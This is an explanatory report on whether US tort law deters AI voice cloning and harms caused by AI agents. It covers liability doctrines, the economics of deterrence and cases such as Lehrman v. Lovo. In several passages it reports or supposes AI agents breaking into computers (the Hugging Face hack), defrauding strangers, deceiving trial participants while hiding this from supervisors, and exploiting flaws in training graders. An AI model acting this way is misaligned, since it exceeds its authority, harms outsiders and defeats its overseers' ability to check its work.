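# Whether Existing Tort Law Can Deter AI Impersonation and Misconduct by AI Agents

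## What tort law is, who can be sued, and what deterrence means

Tort law lets a person who has been harmed sue whoever is legally responsible, usually for money and sometimes for a court order. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed its main principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Tort law applies to a new technology as soon as the technology appears, without any new statute. For that reason Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects it to be the main law governing the most advanced AI systems until regulation catches up. Whether it also gives AI companies a reason to prevent harm is a separate question. That question arises especially with impersonation or misrepresentation of real people and with injuries that AI systems cause to outsiders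 while carrying out tasks.

In one example of AI impersonation, a company trains a model on recordings of an actor's voice and sells the clone. An advertiser types a script and gets it back in that voice. The actor never agreed and earns nothing. An AI agent is a system that takes actions such as logging in, buying or publishing with little step-by-step direction. In one example of misconduct, someone tells an agent to finish a task, and it breaks into another company's computers to do so. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in the summer of 2026, when they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group then sued OpenAI.

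Up to three parties may be involved with either system. The developer builds or trains the system, the deployer uses it in a product or business, and the user gives it instructions in a particular case. One company can fill several of these roles. The voice company is both developer and deployer, and the advertiser is the user. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the plaintiff in the Hugging Face suit calls OpenAI both developer and deployer. There was no outside customer to blame, since the agents came out of OpenAI's own testing environment.

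### The five doctrines

The right of publicity lets people control certain uses of their name, image or voice, mostly commercial ones. A plaintiff typically has to show that the defendant used their identity without consent and for commercial advantage, and that harm resulted. State laws vary considerably. According to the law firm Orrick, Tennessee's law covers both the knowing use of a person's voice in advertising and the distribution of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorization.

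Defamation requires a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, communicated to at least one other person, that harms the plaintiff's reputation. The plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show carelessness, while a public figure has to show actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

Fraud requires that the defendant knowingly made a false statement, intending someone to rely on it, and that someone justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The natural plaintiff is the person who believed the lie. If a scammer uses an actor's cloned voice to sell a fake investment, the investor has an obvious fraud claim, but the actor probably needs to sue on other grounds.

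Negligence has four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was not too remote or unforeseeable. The Congressional Research Service adds that courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, such as lost revenue. That could matter a lot in the break-in case, where the victim may lose staff time and business but suffer no physical damage.

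Products liability makes a commercial seller liable for injuries caused by a defect that the product had when it was sold. The defect can be in the manufacture, the design or the warnings. Lawyers call this strict liability because the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that harmful AI outputs usually count as design defects, which depend on whether the seller could reasonably have made the product safer. That test is close to negligence, so liability in these cases is less strict than the name suggests.

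### Why nobody can sue the AI system

Only a legal person can owe a duty, be sued or pay damages, a category that covers human beings, companies and a few other entities the law recognizes. AI agents are outside it, so liability must fall on someone upstream, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah wrote this exclusion into law between 2022 and 2024, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticizes those laws as premature. In April 2026, Tennessee clarified that "person" in its code does not include AI or software, as FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records.

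A company might still try to blame its software, as Air Canada did when its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 dollars.

Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The change is modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports that no defendant was known to have won with that defense, and it stresses that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. The enacted text also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability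 and other people's fault, which business groups had feared the bill would exclude.

All this assumes that a person or company is responsible for the agent. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, thinks suits against companies can be effective but do not cover agents with no owner. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan notes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such human, and making it a legal person would not supply one.

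### Vicarious liability and agency

Courts sometimes hold one party liable for another's conduct. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer was careful. If an employee carelessly crashes a company car and injures someone, the injured person can sue the company if the employee was driving on company business, but ordinarily not if the employee was acting outside the scope of the job.

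Agency law covers more than employment. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines an agency relationship as one in which a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The principal is liable for torts within the agent's actual authority and for torts that the principal ratifies (approves afterwards). *Governing AI Agents* (2025) takes that rule from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

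Scholars disagree about how well these rules apply to software. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can use existing doctrines to attribute an AI system's conduct to the humans behind it, because the law has always inferred or imputed intent when it needed to. A corporation, for example, has no mind but can still commit crimes. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, sees a gap in this reasoning. *Respondeat superior* applies only if the employee committed a tort, a tort is the breach of a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. Courts could treat software as if it had duties and ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort. O'Keefe prefers to impose actual duties on AI agents, without rights, partly because the comparison to a human works less well once an agent can copy itself or deal with hundreds of people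 at once.

The scope rule is also a problem when an agent causes harm unrelated to its task. Ramakrishnan imagines a user sending an agent to buy party supplies online, and the agent defrauding a stranger in an unrelated exchange along the way. Treating that fraud as part of the agent's job would badly strain the doctrine. The break-in case looks easier because the agent broke in to complete its task. Vicarious liability also fails when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the model then no longer acts on the developer's behalf or under its control.

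A plaintiff can avoid most of these puzzles by suing the humans for their own conduct. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, list careless training or supervision of an AI program, and careless hosting of one for others to use, as grounds for liability alongside the program's acts. They would hold companies to objective standards such as reasonable care, and would not let anyone lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. In a direct claim, however, the plaintiff must prove that somebody at the company fell short of the standard, which vicarious liability would not require.

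### What Section 230 and the First Amendment protect

Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a diner posts a review falsely accusing a restaurant owner of theft, the owner can sue the diner but generally not the review site. This protection does not cover content that the service helped create or develop. The statute also does not affect intellectual property law, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property for this purpose.

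The First Amendment limits how government may restrict speech, and it applies to tort suits because a court that awards damages for speech is exercising government power. The actual malice rule comes from this limit. The First Amendment also strongly protects news, satire and commentary about real people, even when those people object, which is one reason publicity claims succeed mostly against commercial uses. Advertising gets less protection, and fraud gets essentially none.

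The usual justification is that speakers who fear a lawsuit will also hold back lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reasoning does not apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and feel no fear. They have a point about the program, but a developer worried about damages could make its chatbot refuse to discuss real people at all, and users would lose accurate information as well as false information.

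### How a case moves through court

Suppose the actor sues the voice company. The case begins with a complaint, which states what the actor alleges and wants but does not prove the allegations. The actor does not yet need to know who made the decisive choice. Och (2026) notes in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs can name developers, deployers and others together and use the evidence to establish later who controlled the risk.

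The company will probably respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives the actor no remedy even if every allegation is true. The judge assumes for the moment that the allegations are true, so if the company loses the motion, the ruling establishes only that such a claim can go forward on such facts. Nobody has yet shown that the company did anything or is liable. *Whodunit?* (Pearson, 2026) is suitably careful in citing *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 discrimination case over hiring software, for the holding that Workday "could be liable", which is as far as a judge can go at that stage. A ruling for the company may be more informative because it can close off similar claims, although judges often let plaintiffs fix the complaint and try again.

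Next comes discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The Justice Speakers Institute says this can reveal internal records of decisions about warnings, testing timelines and user monitoring. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. If the case survives, a jury or judge decides at trial what happened, normally by asking what is more likely than not. A trial verdict settles the dispute between the parties but doesn't bind other courts. An appeals court reviews the decision for legal error, usually without hearing the evidence again, and its published rulings generally bind the courts below it.

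Settlement can end a case at any point. The defendant usually admits nothing, the amount often stays secret, and the deal sets no precedent. A 14-year-old boy who had used a chatbot heavily died by suicide, and his family sued Character.AI and Google. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the suit proceed in 2025 and that the companies settled in January 2026, so no jury ruled on the family's claims.

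Most AI-related tort disputes end before a judge decides them, law professor Anat Lior says in Drexel News Blog's *When Interactions with AI cause harm, who is responsible?* (2025). The suits filed are also an unrepresentative sample of harms. Most products liability cases against generative AI companies concern a user who died, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*. Someone with a small loss may find a lawsuit too expensive, and someone who never learns that an AI system caused the loss cannot sue. When the Hugging Face complaint arrived, Lotz noted, there were already reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behavior by agents. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of harm, and the share that plaintiffs win is a poor guide to the strength of an ordinary claim.

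### Compensation and deterrence

Tort law compensates the injured, deters harmful conduct and sometimes punishes it. Compensation addresses a loss that has already happened, while deterrence prevents harm by making people expect to pay for it. Either can happen without the other. If a voice company's insurer pays an actor whose voice the company cloned, and the company goes on selling clones as before, the actor has been compensated but the company has not been deterred. A rival that reads about the case and starts checking for consent has been deterred without paying anyone.

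The plaintiff in the Hugging Face case is seeking an injunction as a deterrent. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes the injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop their systems. Damages would instead have to deter the company by costing it money. Herbosch writes that a company may skip a safety measure if it expects liability claims to cost less than the measure.

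This report judges every doctrine and piece of evidence by whether the prospect of paying for harm changes what a company builds, tests, releases or monitors. Requiring proof of consent before cloning a voice would count as a change, and so would cutting off an agent's internet access during a risky test. Buying more insurance would count only if the insurer demanded safer practices in return. It also matters whether the change makes systems safer. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of liability may lead developers to investigate and disclose fewer of the risks their systems pose, since what they find could later help a plaintiff.

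## What economic theory predicts about liability and precaution

Economists who study tort law usually assume that a firm tries to keep its costs down, so it takes a precaution when doing so costs less than the liability it avoids. This works well for everyone else only if the firm's liability is close to the harm it causes. The disputes over AI liability are largely about why liability might differ from harm, and which legal rule would bring the two closer.

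### When a precaution is worth its cost

In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, proposed a test for carelessness in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Juries rarely see the formula; California's standard instruction, for example, tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Economists still use the formula as shorthand for reasonable care.

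A company that sells cloned voices could require proof that the person on each recording has agreed to the cloning. If this consent check costs $400,000 a year and prevents 100 harms of $20,000 each, P × L is $2 million a year, five times the cost of the check. A company that omits the check is therefore negligent under Hand's test.

Most firms choose how much care to take as well as whether to take any. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) uses x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Beyond that level, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm. For example, if the voice company had to spend another $300,000 a year on phone calls to the speakers to prevent five more harms totaling $100,000, the law should not encourage it to do so.

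### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule the firm pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays for every harm it causes. In the simplest version of the model, both rules lead to the same amount of care, so the voice company buys the consent check under either one. A strictly liable firm bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes their sum. If courts set the negligence standard at that level, a firm under the negligence rule meets the standard to avoid liability and stops there because further care gains it nothing.

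Strict liability and negligence give firms different incentives when courts know less than the firm does. Under strict liability, a court has to establish the harm and who caused it, while under negligence it must also work out how much care was worth taking and how much the defendant took. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts can't observe this, so they can't include it in the standard, and a negligence rule gives the driver no reason to do it. A strictly liable driver has a reason to check because doing so prevents accidents the driver would have to pay for. Under negligence, courts' mistakes also affect how much care firms take. Firms that can't predict how a court will judge them tend to take too much care, and firms that know the standard is too low will just meet it.

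Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, added that liability rules also affect how often people engage in a risky activity. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for those accidents and so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. A strictly liable driver makes a trip only when it is worth more than the damages it can be expected to cause. Someone who does an activity z times and gets a benefit of b(z) will maximize b(z) − zx under negligence, whereas the socially best z maximizes b(z) − z(x + p(x)h), where x is the cost of taking care each time, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm an accident causes.

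For a business, this works through prices. Suppose that some customers get past the consent check with forged consent, and their clones cause 20 harms a year that cost the victims $400,000 in total. The company pays none of this under negligence but all of it under strict liability. If it sells 50,000 clones a year, strict liability raises the price of each by about $8. Customers who don't think a clone is worth the higher price stop buying, so there are fewer clones and fewer forgeries.

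Liability also matters more when the victims are not customers of the business that harms them. Diners who know which restaurants are dirty will avoid them or pay less, so restaurants have some reason to be clean even without lawsuits. Pedestrians can't put the same pressure on a taxi company. Neither can an actor whose voice a stranger clones, or a company whose servers someone else's AI agent breaks into, put that pressure on the AI company. The market does little to protect these victims, so they depend on liability more than an AI company's own users do.

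Victims can sometimes take precautions too. A company can patch its servers, but it has less reason to if it can always recover its losses in full. Courts can reduce or deny damages to careless victims, but Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can also lead both sides to the right level of activity. Strict liability is better when restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. That looks true of voice cloning, since an actor can do little to prevent it except avoid speaking in public.

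American courts nevertheless use strict liability sparingly. They generally require an activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) rejects the second requirement in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. As Ramakrishnan points out, dangerous AI capabilities will probably spread to many developers, and the more common they become, the harder it could be to apply strict liability to them.

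### When few victims sue

Now suppose that only 5% of the voice company's victims sue and win, rather than all of them. Of the 100 harms that the check would prevent each year, five lead to damages, totaling $100,000. The check would save the company that $100,000 but cost $400,000, so the company will not pay for it. The victims lose $2 million a year from these harms and recover $100,000.

Victims have understandable reasons not to sue. Shavell gives an example in which an injurer could spend $1 to cut the chance of a $100 harm from certainty to 1%, but suing would cost the victim $200. Nobody sues, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution, and society loses $100. If the injurer knew that victims would always sue, it would spend the $1, and the total expected cost, including the rare lawsuit, would be $4. But a victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to consider how the threat of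 lawsuits protects other people.

Conversely, a lawsuit can be worthwhile for the plaintiff without changing anyone's behavior. Shavell cites estimates that administration costs at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim, so such lawsuits are an expensive way to transfer money.

One solution is to raise damages when successful lawsuits are rare. If a fraction q of harms leads to payment, courts can multiply damages by 1/q. Here the multiplier is 1/0.05, or 20. Each of the five successful plaintiffs receives $400,000, for a total of $2 million. The company again faces the full cost of the harm it causes, so it buys the check.

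Any multiplier above 4 would make liability more expensive than the check, but only the full 20 would lead the company to weigh costlier precautions correctly and charge the right price for its clones. A multiplier of 20 means punitive damages of 19 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. A multiplier of 5 would mean a ratio of only 4 to 1. The more serious obstacle is that courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the fact that few victims sue doesn't show that the company acted with either.

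### When the firm cannot pay

Now suppose every victim sues and wins, but the company has only $250,000 in assets and no insurance. The victims are awarded $2 million in total and collect at most $250,000 of it. The owners would rather risk $250,000 than spend $400,000 of the year's revenue, so the company still skips the check. Multiplying the damages wouldn't change this, because the victims couldn't collect the extra money either.

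Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. This can happen in the voice-cloning business, where one company, Lovo, has already gone bankrupt. A firm with few assets will still take cheap precautions. If a $100,000 safety check prevented all the harms, a firm with $250,000 in assets would buy it to protect them.

Even a very rich developer is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion in damage, and three safety programs it might adopt. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those numbers. The developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its expected loss is a fortieth of the expected harm.

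| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss if liable | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society because it reduces the combined cost of safety and harm to $400 million. A strictly liable developer picks the basic program because its own costs would total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

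Negligence can do better than strict liability here, as Ramakrishnan argues. If courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing even if a disaster occurs, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic program. A company's lawyers can also tell its executives that following best practices offers some protection from ruin, which they couldn't say under strict liability.

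Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programs. The numbers support this for the advanced program but not for the comprehensive one, which costs $200 million. A developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million, so no liability rule that works only by putting the developer's $5 billion at risk can make the comprehensive program worth its cost to the developer.

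The threat of insolvency could also make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan worries that it might rush into something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Charging for near misses

Courts cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves no functioning courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts instead charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

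In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting people, so it deceives and pressures them into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive an equal share of that $2 billion, or $20 million, in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

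This would let liability address risks that compensation alone cannot, but it would be difficult for courts. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1, and Weil acknowledges that judges have resisted high multiples and that plaintiffs could rarely prove malice or recklessness. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes dropping the malice and recklessness requirement for such cases. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models, so that someone more cautious than the developer assesses the risk first.

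The $2 billion charge is also too low unless the revealing accident is certain to happen and to end in a judgment. If only one such deployment in ten led to a successful lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would need to be $20 billion to make up for this, just as the voice company's damages had to go up when few victims sued. Many developers could not pay $20 billion.

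Weil concedes that the plan fails if small accidents rarely precede large ones. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the small harm correlates with the large risk, so that a company saves the most by fixing their common causes. A jury would then need evidence of that correlation as well as of the risk itself.

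### Whether strict liability would suppress useful AI

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers too cautious, because they pay for the harm their models cause but don't capture all of the benefits. Suppose users ask a chatbot about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most of them have good reasons, and the developer earns little from helping them. If it must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will train the model to refuse far too often. A negligence rule would make it pay only when answering was unreasonable. The problem with strict liability is especially large for a foundation model, a general-purpose model that can power a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent, because its uses are so varied.

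Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward developers for benefits they aren't paid for, and would still make them pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for AI development in general would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse to answer the question about medicine. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would change that, and no legislature is likely to create one.

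Ramakrishnan's argument is the more persuasive one on questions like this. It is weaker for cloned voices, because a consent check is a small burden on customers who have consent, and customers who lack it cause most of the harm. Its strength for agents is somewhere in between, because an agent built to be cautious about logging in to someone else's system will sometimes stop even when its user has permission.

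Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to invent new safety methods. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so research into new methods may be the most valuable precaution. A court applying negligence can compare a developer's precautions with established practice, but it can't easily fault the developer for failing to invent something. Under strict liability, the developer gains from any invention that reduces the harm it must pay for. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil goes further, arguing that negligence law "has no purchase" on failures that current science cannot predict or prevent.

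Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. Releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk can itself be careless, just as a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan's argument is a good answer to the claim that developers would escape liability altogether, but not to the point about research. A court can much more easily find a developer careless for releasing a model than for failing to discover a better way to train it.

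The rules may differ less in practice than this debate suggests. Ramakrishnan would let a plaintiff reach the jury without separate evidence of carelessness by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

### Adjusting the rules or dividing them up

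*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) argues that AI systems are similar enough to traditional products for existing law to work with targeted changes. Special difficulties arise mainly with systems that are very complex or that bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them. Courts have found ways to handle uncertainty about causes in medical malpractice cases, where a patient often can't be sure that better treatment would have helped.

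Herbosch would also treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Manufacturing defects bring strict liability, so a developer would have reason to improve its data even in ways that no court could have specified in advance. The change would do nothing about victims who never sue or developers who can't pay, and it might not cover an agent that misbehaves because of how the developer rewarded it in training.

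Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some uses of AI, and products liability, strict liability or new legislation to others. They worry less than many scholars about how hard it is to see inside an AI system, because a court can judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the system reached a decision. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, also opposes a blanket rule of strict liability for AI, because an AI-enabled treadmill is much less dangerous than an AI demolition robot.

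The economic model supports matching the liability rule to how the AI is used. Strict liability suits a voice-cloning service whose victims are strangers, and negligence suits a medical chatbot whose benefits go mostly to people who pay little for them. But the same foundation model might power both, and the developer would have to choose its precautions before litigants had settled which rule applied. Abraham and Sharkey think the critical question is whether tort law can manage different rules for what looks like one technology.

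### The incentive not to investigate

A firm can reduce its liability by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. With damages multiplied by 20, each successful claim costs the voice company $400,000, which makes the consent check worth buying. But if the company stops keeping records of who cloned whose voice, and the share of victims who win falls from 5% to below 1%, it expects to pay less than $400,000 a year and is again better off without the check. The multiplier also makes concealment 20 times more valuable to the company.

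Ramakrishnan worries mainly that liability could discourage AI developers from testing for dangers. If a developer finds a danger, its findings could help a plaintiff prove causation, and could support punitive damages by showing that the developer knew of the risk. Regulators push companies in many other risky industries to test anyway. In Ramakrishnan's view, AI developers face no comparable regime, and society depends on them to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

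Strict liability would not remove the problem and might make part of it worse. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, victims of a cyberattack may be able to prove from its logs that the criminal used that model. If the developer lets anyone download the model, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. So the riskier kind of release leads to fewer successful claims. Under negligence, the developer must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless, but under strict liability nothing offsets it.

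*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful. It draws on case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers the liability of responsible developers. Ramakrishnan also accepts that a company can use its testing records to show reasonable care. But a company must decide whether to test before it knows what the tests will find. Developers therefore have reason to test when they expect good results and to avoid testing when they suspect a serious problem, even though testing would be more useful in the second case.

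Legislatures could try to reverse this incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they injure someone after failing to look for the harm or to hire independent evaluators. Investigating would then cost developers less than not investigating, at least for harms that eventually come to light. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough and wants regulation that requires developers to investigate in advance. In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but now says that they are emerging.

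### Which alignment precautions a court could see

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developer, the law and the people it affects require. Liability encourages a developer to work on alignment only if that work reduces what the developer expects to pay. Under a negligence rule, this depends heavily on whether a court could see and judge the work.

In training, a developer can show a model examples of good conduct, write down the principles it should follow, and avoid rewarding it for cheating. The last precaution is difficult because training with automated graders can reward a model for exploiting flaws in the graders, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2026. A court could read the principles and find out whether the developer did any safety training. It would find it much harder to decide whether different rewards would have stopped an agent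 from breaking into a particular computer.

Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities, pay outsiders to attack it, and give independent researchers access. Testing leaves a better record, so a court can learn who ran the tests, when, and for how long. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, for example, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly. It is harder for a court to learn how hard the testers looked for problems and which worrying ideas they never followed up.

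Release decisions are the easiest to observe. A developer can keep a model on its own servers or let people download it, offer it to trusted users first, monitor how people use it, and guard it against theft. It can also limit what its agents can reach during internal tests. Each of these choices leaves behind contracts, logs or settings. Courts can also compare the choices with industry safety standards. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow those standards as strong evidence of negligence.

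A negligence rule should therefore affect how developers release models more than how they train them. It should also favor precautions that competitors already use. Strict liability could also affect the hidden work in training, but only for harms that victims trace to the developer and collect damages for.

Even when a precaution is visible, causation can be hard to prove. A plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a test must normally also show that running it would have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the developer to delay the release. Weil sees this requirement as another reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax it when the evidence of carelessness is strong. For example, when a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded the warning.

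### The numbers that theory does not supply

The voice company's decision depends entirely on the figures, which were chosen for illustration. When each harm is $20,000, the company buys the check if more than 20% of victims sue and win. That threshold falls to 8% if each harm is $50,000 and rises to 80% if each is $5,000. At $3,000, the check costs more than the harm it prevents, so it is not worth buying. Some harms are also hard to measure, such as the damage from hearing one's own voice endorse something repellent, though an actor's lost fee might be easy.

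For the developer, L is the amount a court will award, which may be much less than the victim loses. If a company loses only staff time and business to an agent's break-in, and the court refuses damages for purely economic loss, the developer expects to pay nothing no matter how many victims sue. This calculation can also understate deterrence because it leaves out bad publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputations than by costing them money.

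The uncertainty is greatest for catastrophes. Weil's 0.2% risk and Ramakrishnan's 2% are hypothetical, and changing either by a factor of ten would change which precautions are worth taking. Weil calls estimating such risks a formidable challenge. He adds that regulators would have to make the same estimates earlier, before any accident had given them evidence.

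## Court decisions on cloned voices and likenesses

American courts let people sue over imitations of their voices long before AI could produce them. In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing in a television commercial for Ford. Her manager declined, so the agency hired one of Midler's former backup singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, but Midler sued over the imitation of her voice. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court held that she had a claim under California law.

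Midler had to prove that her voice was distinctive and widely known, and that the defendants had deliberately imitated it to sell a product. She couldn't rely on California's publicity statute because the court read it to cover only a person's actual voice, and the voice in the commercial was the backup singer's. Her claim came from judge-made law instead, and a jury later awarded her $400,000 against the agency.

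Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, had to prove the same things after Frito-Lay's agency hired a singer to imitate his gravelly voice in a Doritos advertisement. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation: $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for his distress, and $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future earnings from publicity. The court also upheld $2 million in punitive damages.

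Midler won her appeal a few months before the Doritos advertisement aired. The agency's lawyer warned that recent cases created a risk of a lawsuit, but expected Waits to lose because the law does not protect a musical style. The agency went ahead despite the warning. Deterrence depends on what a company's lawyers think a ruling covers, and when there is only a single new ruling, they can easily conclude that it doesn't cover their case.

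### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are professional voice actors whose names most of their listeners would not know. They sued Lovo, a company that sold AI-generated narration, alleging that it sold clones of their voices. Because Lovo had moved to dismiss, the federal judge assumed that their allegations were true (Oetken, 2025, *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*).

According to the complaint, Lovo got the recordings through Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. In October 2019, a user whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee paid Sage $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio ads. He promised that the recordings would stay inside the company. In May 2020, an anonymous user paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for anything else, and the user gave one in writing. Lovo's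 lawyers later identified that user as a Lovo employee.

The actors found out in 2023, when they heard a podcast whose AI narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was offering a clone of his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo said that it had removed the two voices and that their sales had been negligible. The actors say the voices stayed available. They sued in May 2024 for themselves and for a proposed class of other people whose voices Lovo had used, and their amended complaint made 16 claims. Oetken ruled on the claims in July 2025.

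The trademark claims failed mainly because the voices were the product. Federal trademark law protects a name, image or voice when buyers take it as a sign of who made or endorsed something. Oetken accepted that a voice could be such a sign. But he compared the actors' voices to photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which an earlier court had treated as the calendar's contents and not as a sign of who published it. He also worried that a broader rule would let an actor sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar. The false advertising claim failed because Lovo openly sold the voices as clones, and because the federal statute doesn't cover false statements about having a license.

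Copyright law protects a recording but not the voice on it. The Copyright Act expressly allows people to make new recordings that imitate the sounds of an old one, so the clones' output did not infringe. One of Sage's claims survived because Lovo had played part of her actual recording to investors and on YouTube. The claims about training the AI model failed because the actors never explained in their complaint what training was, and Oetken gave them a chance to fix this.

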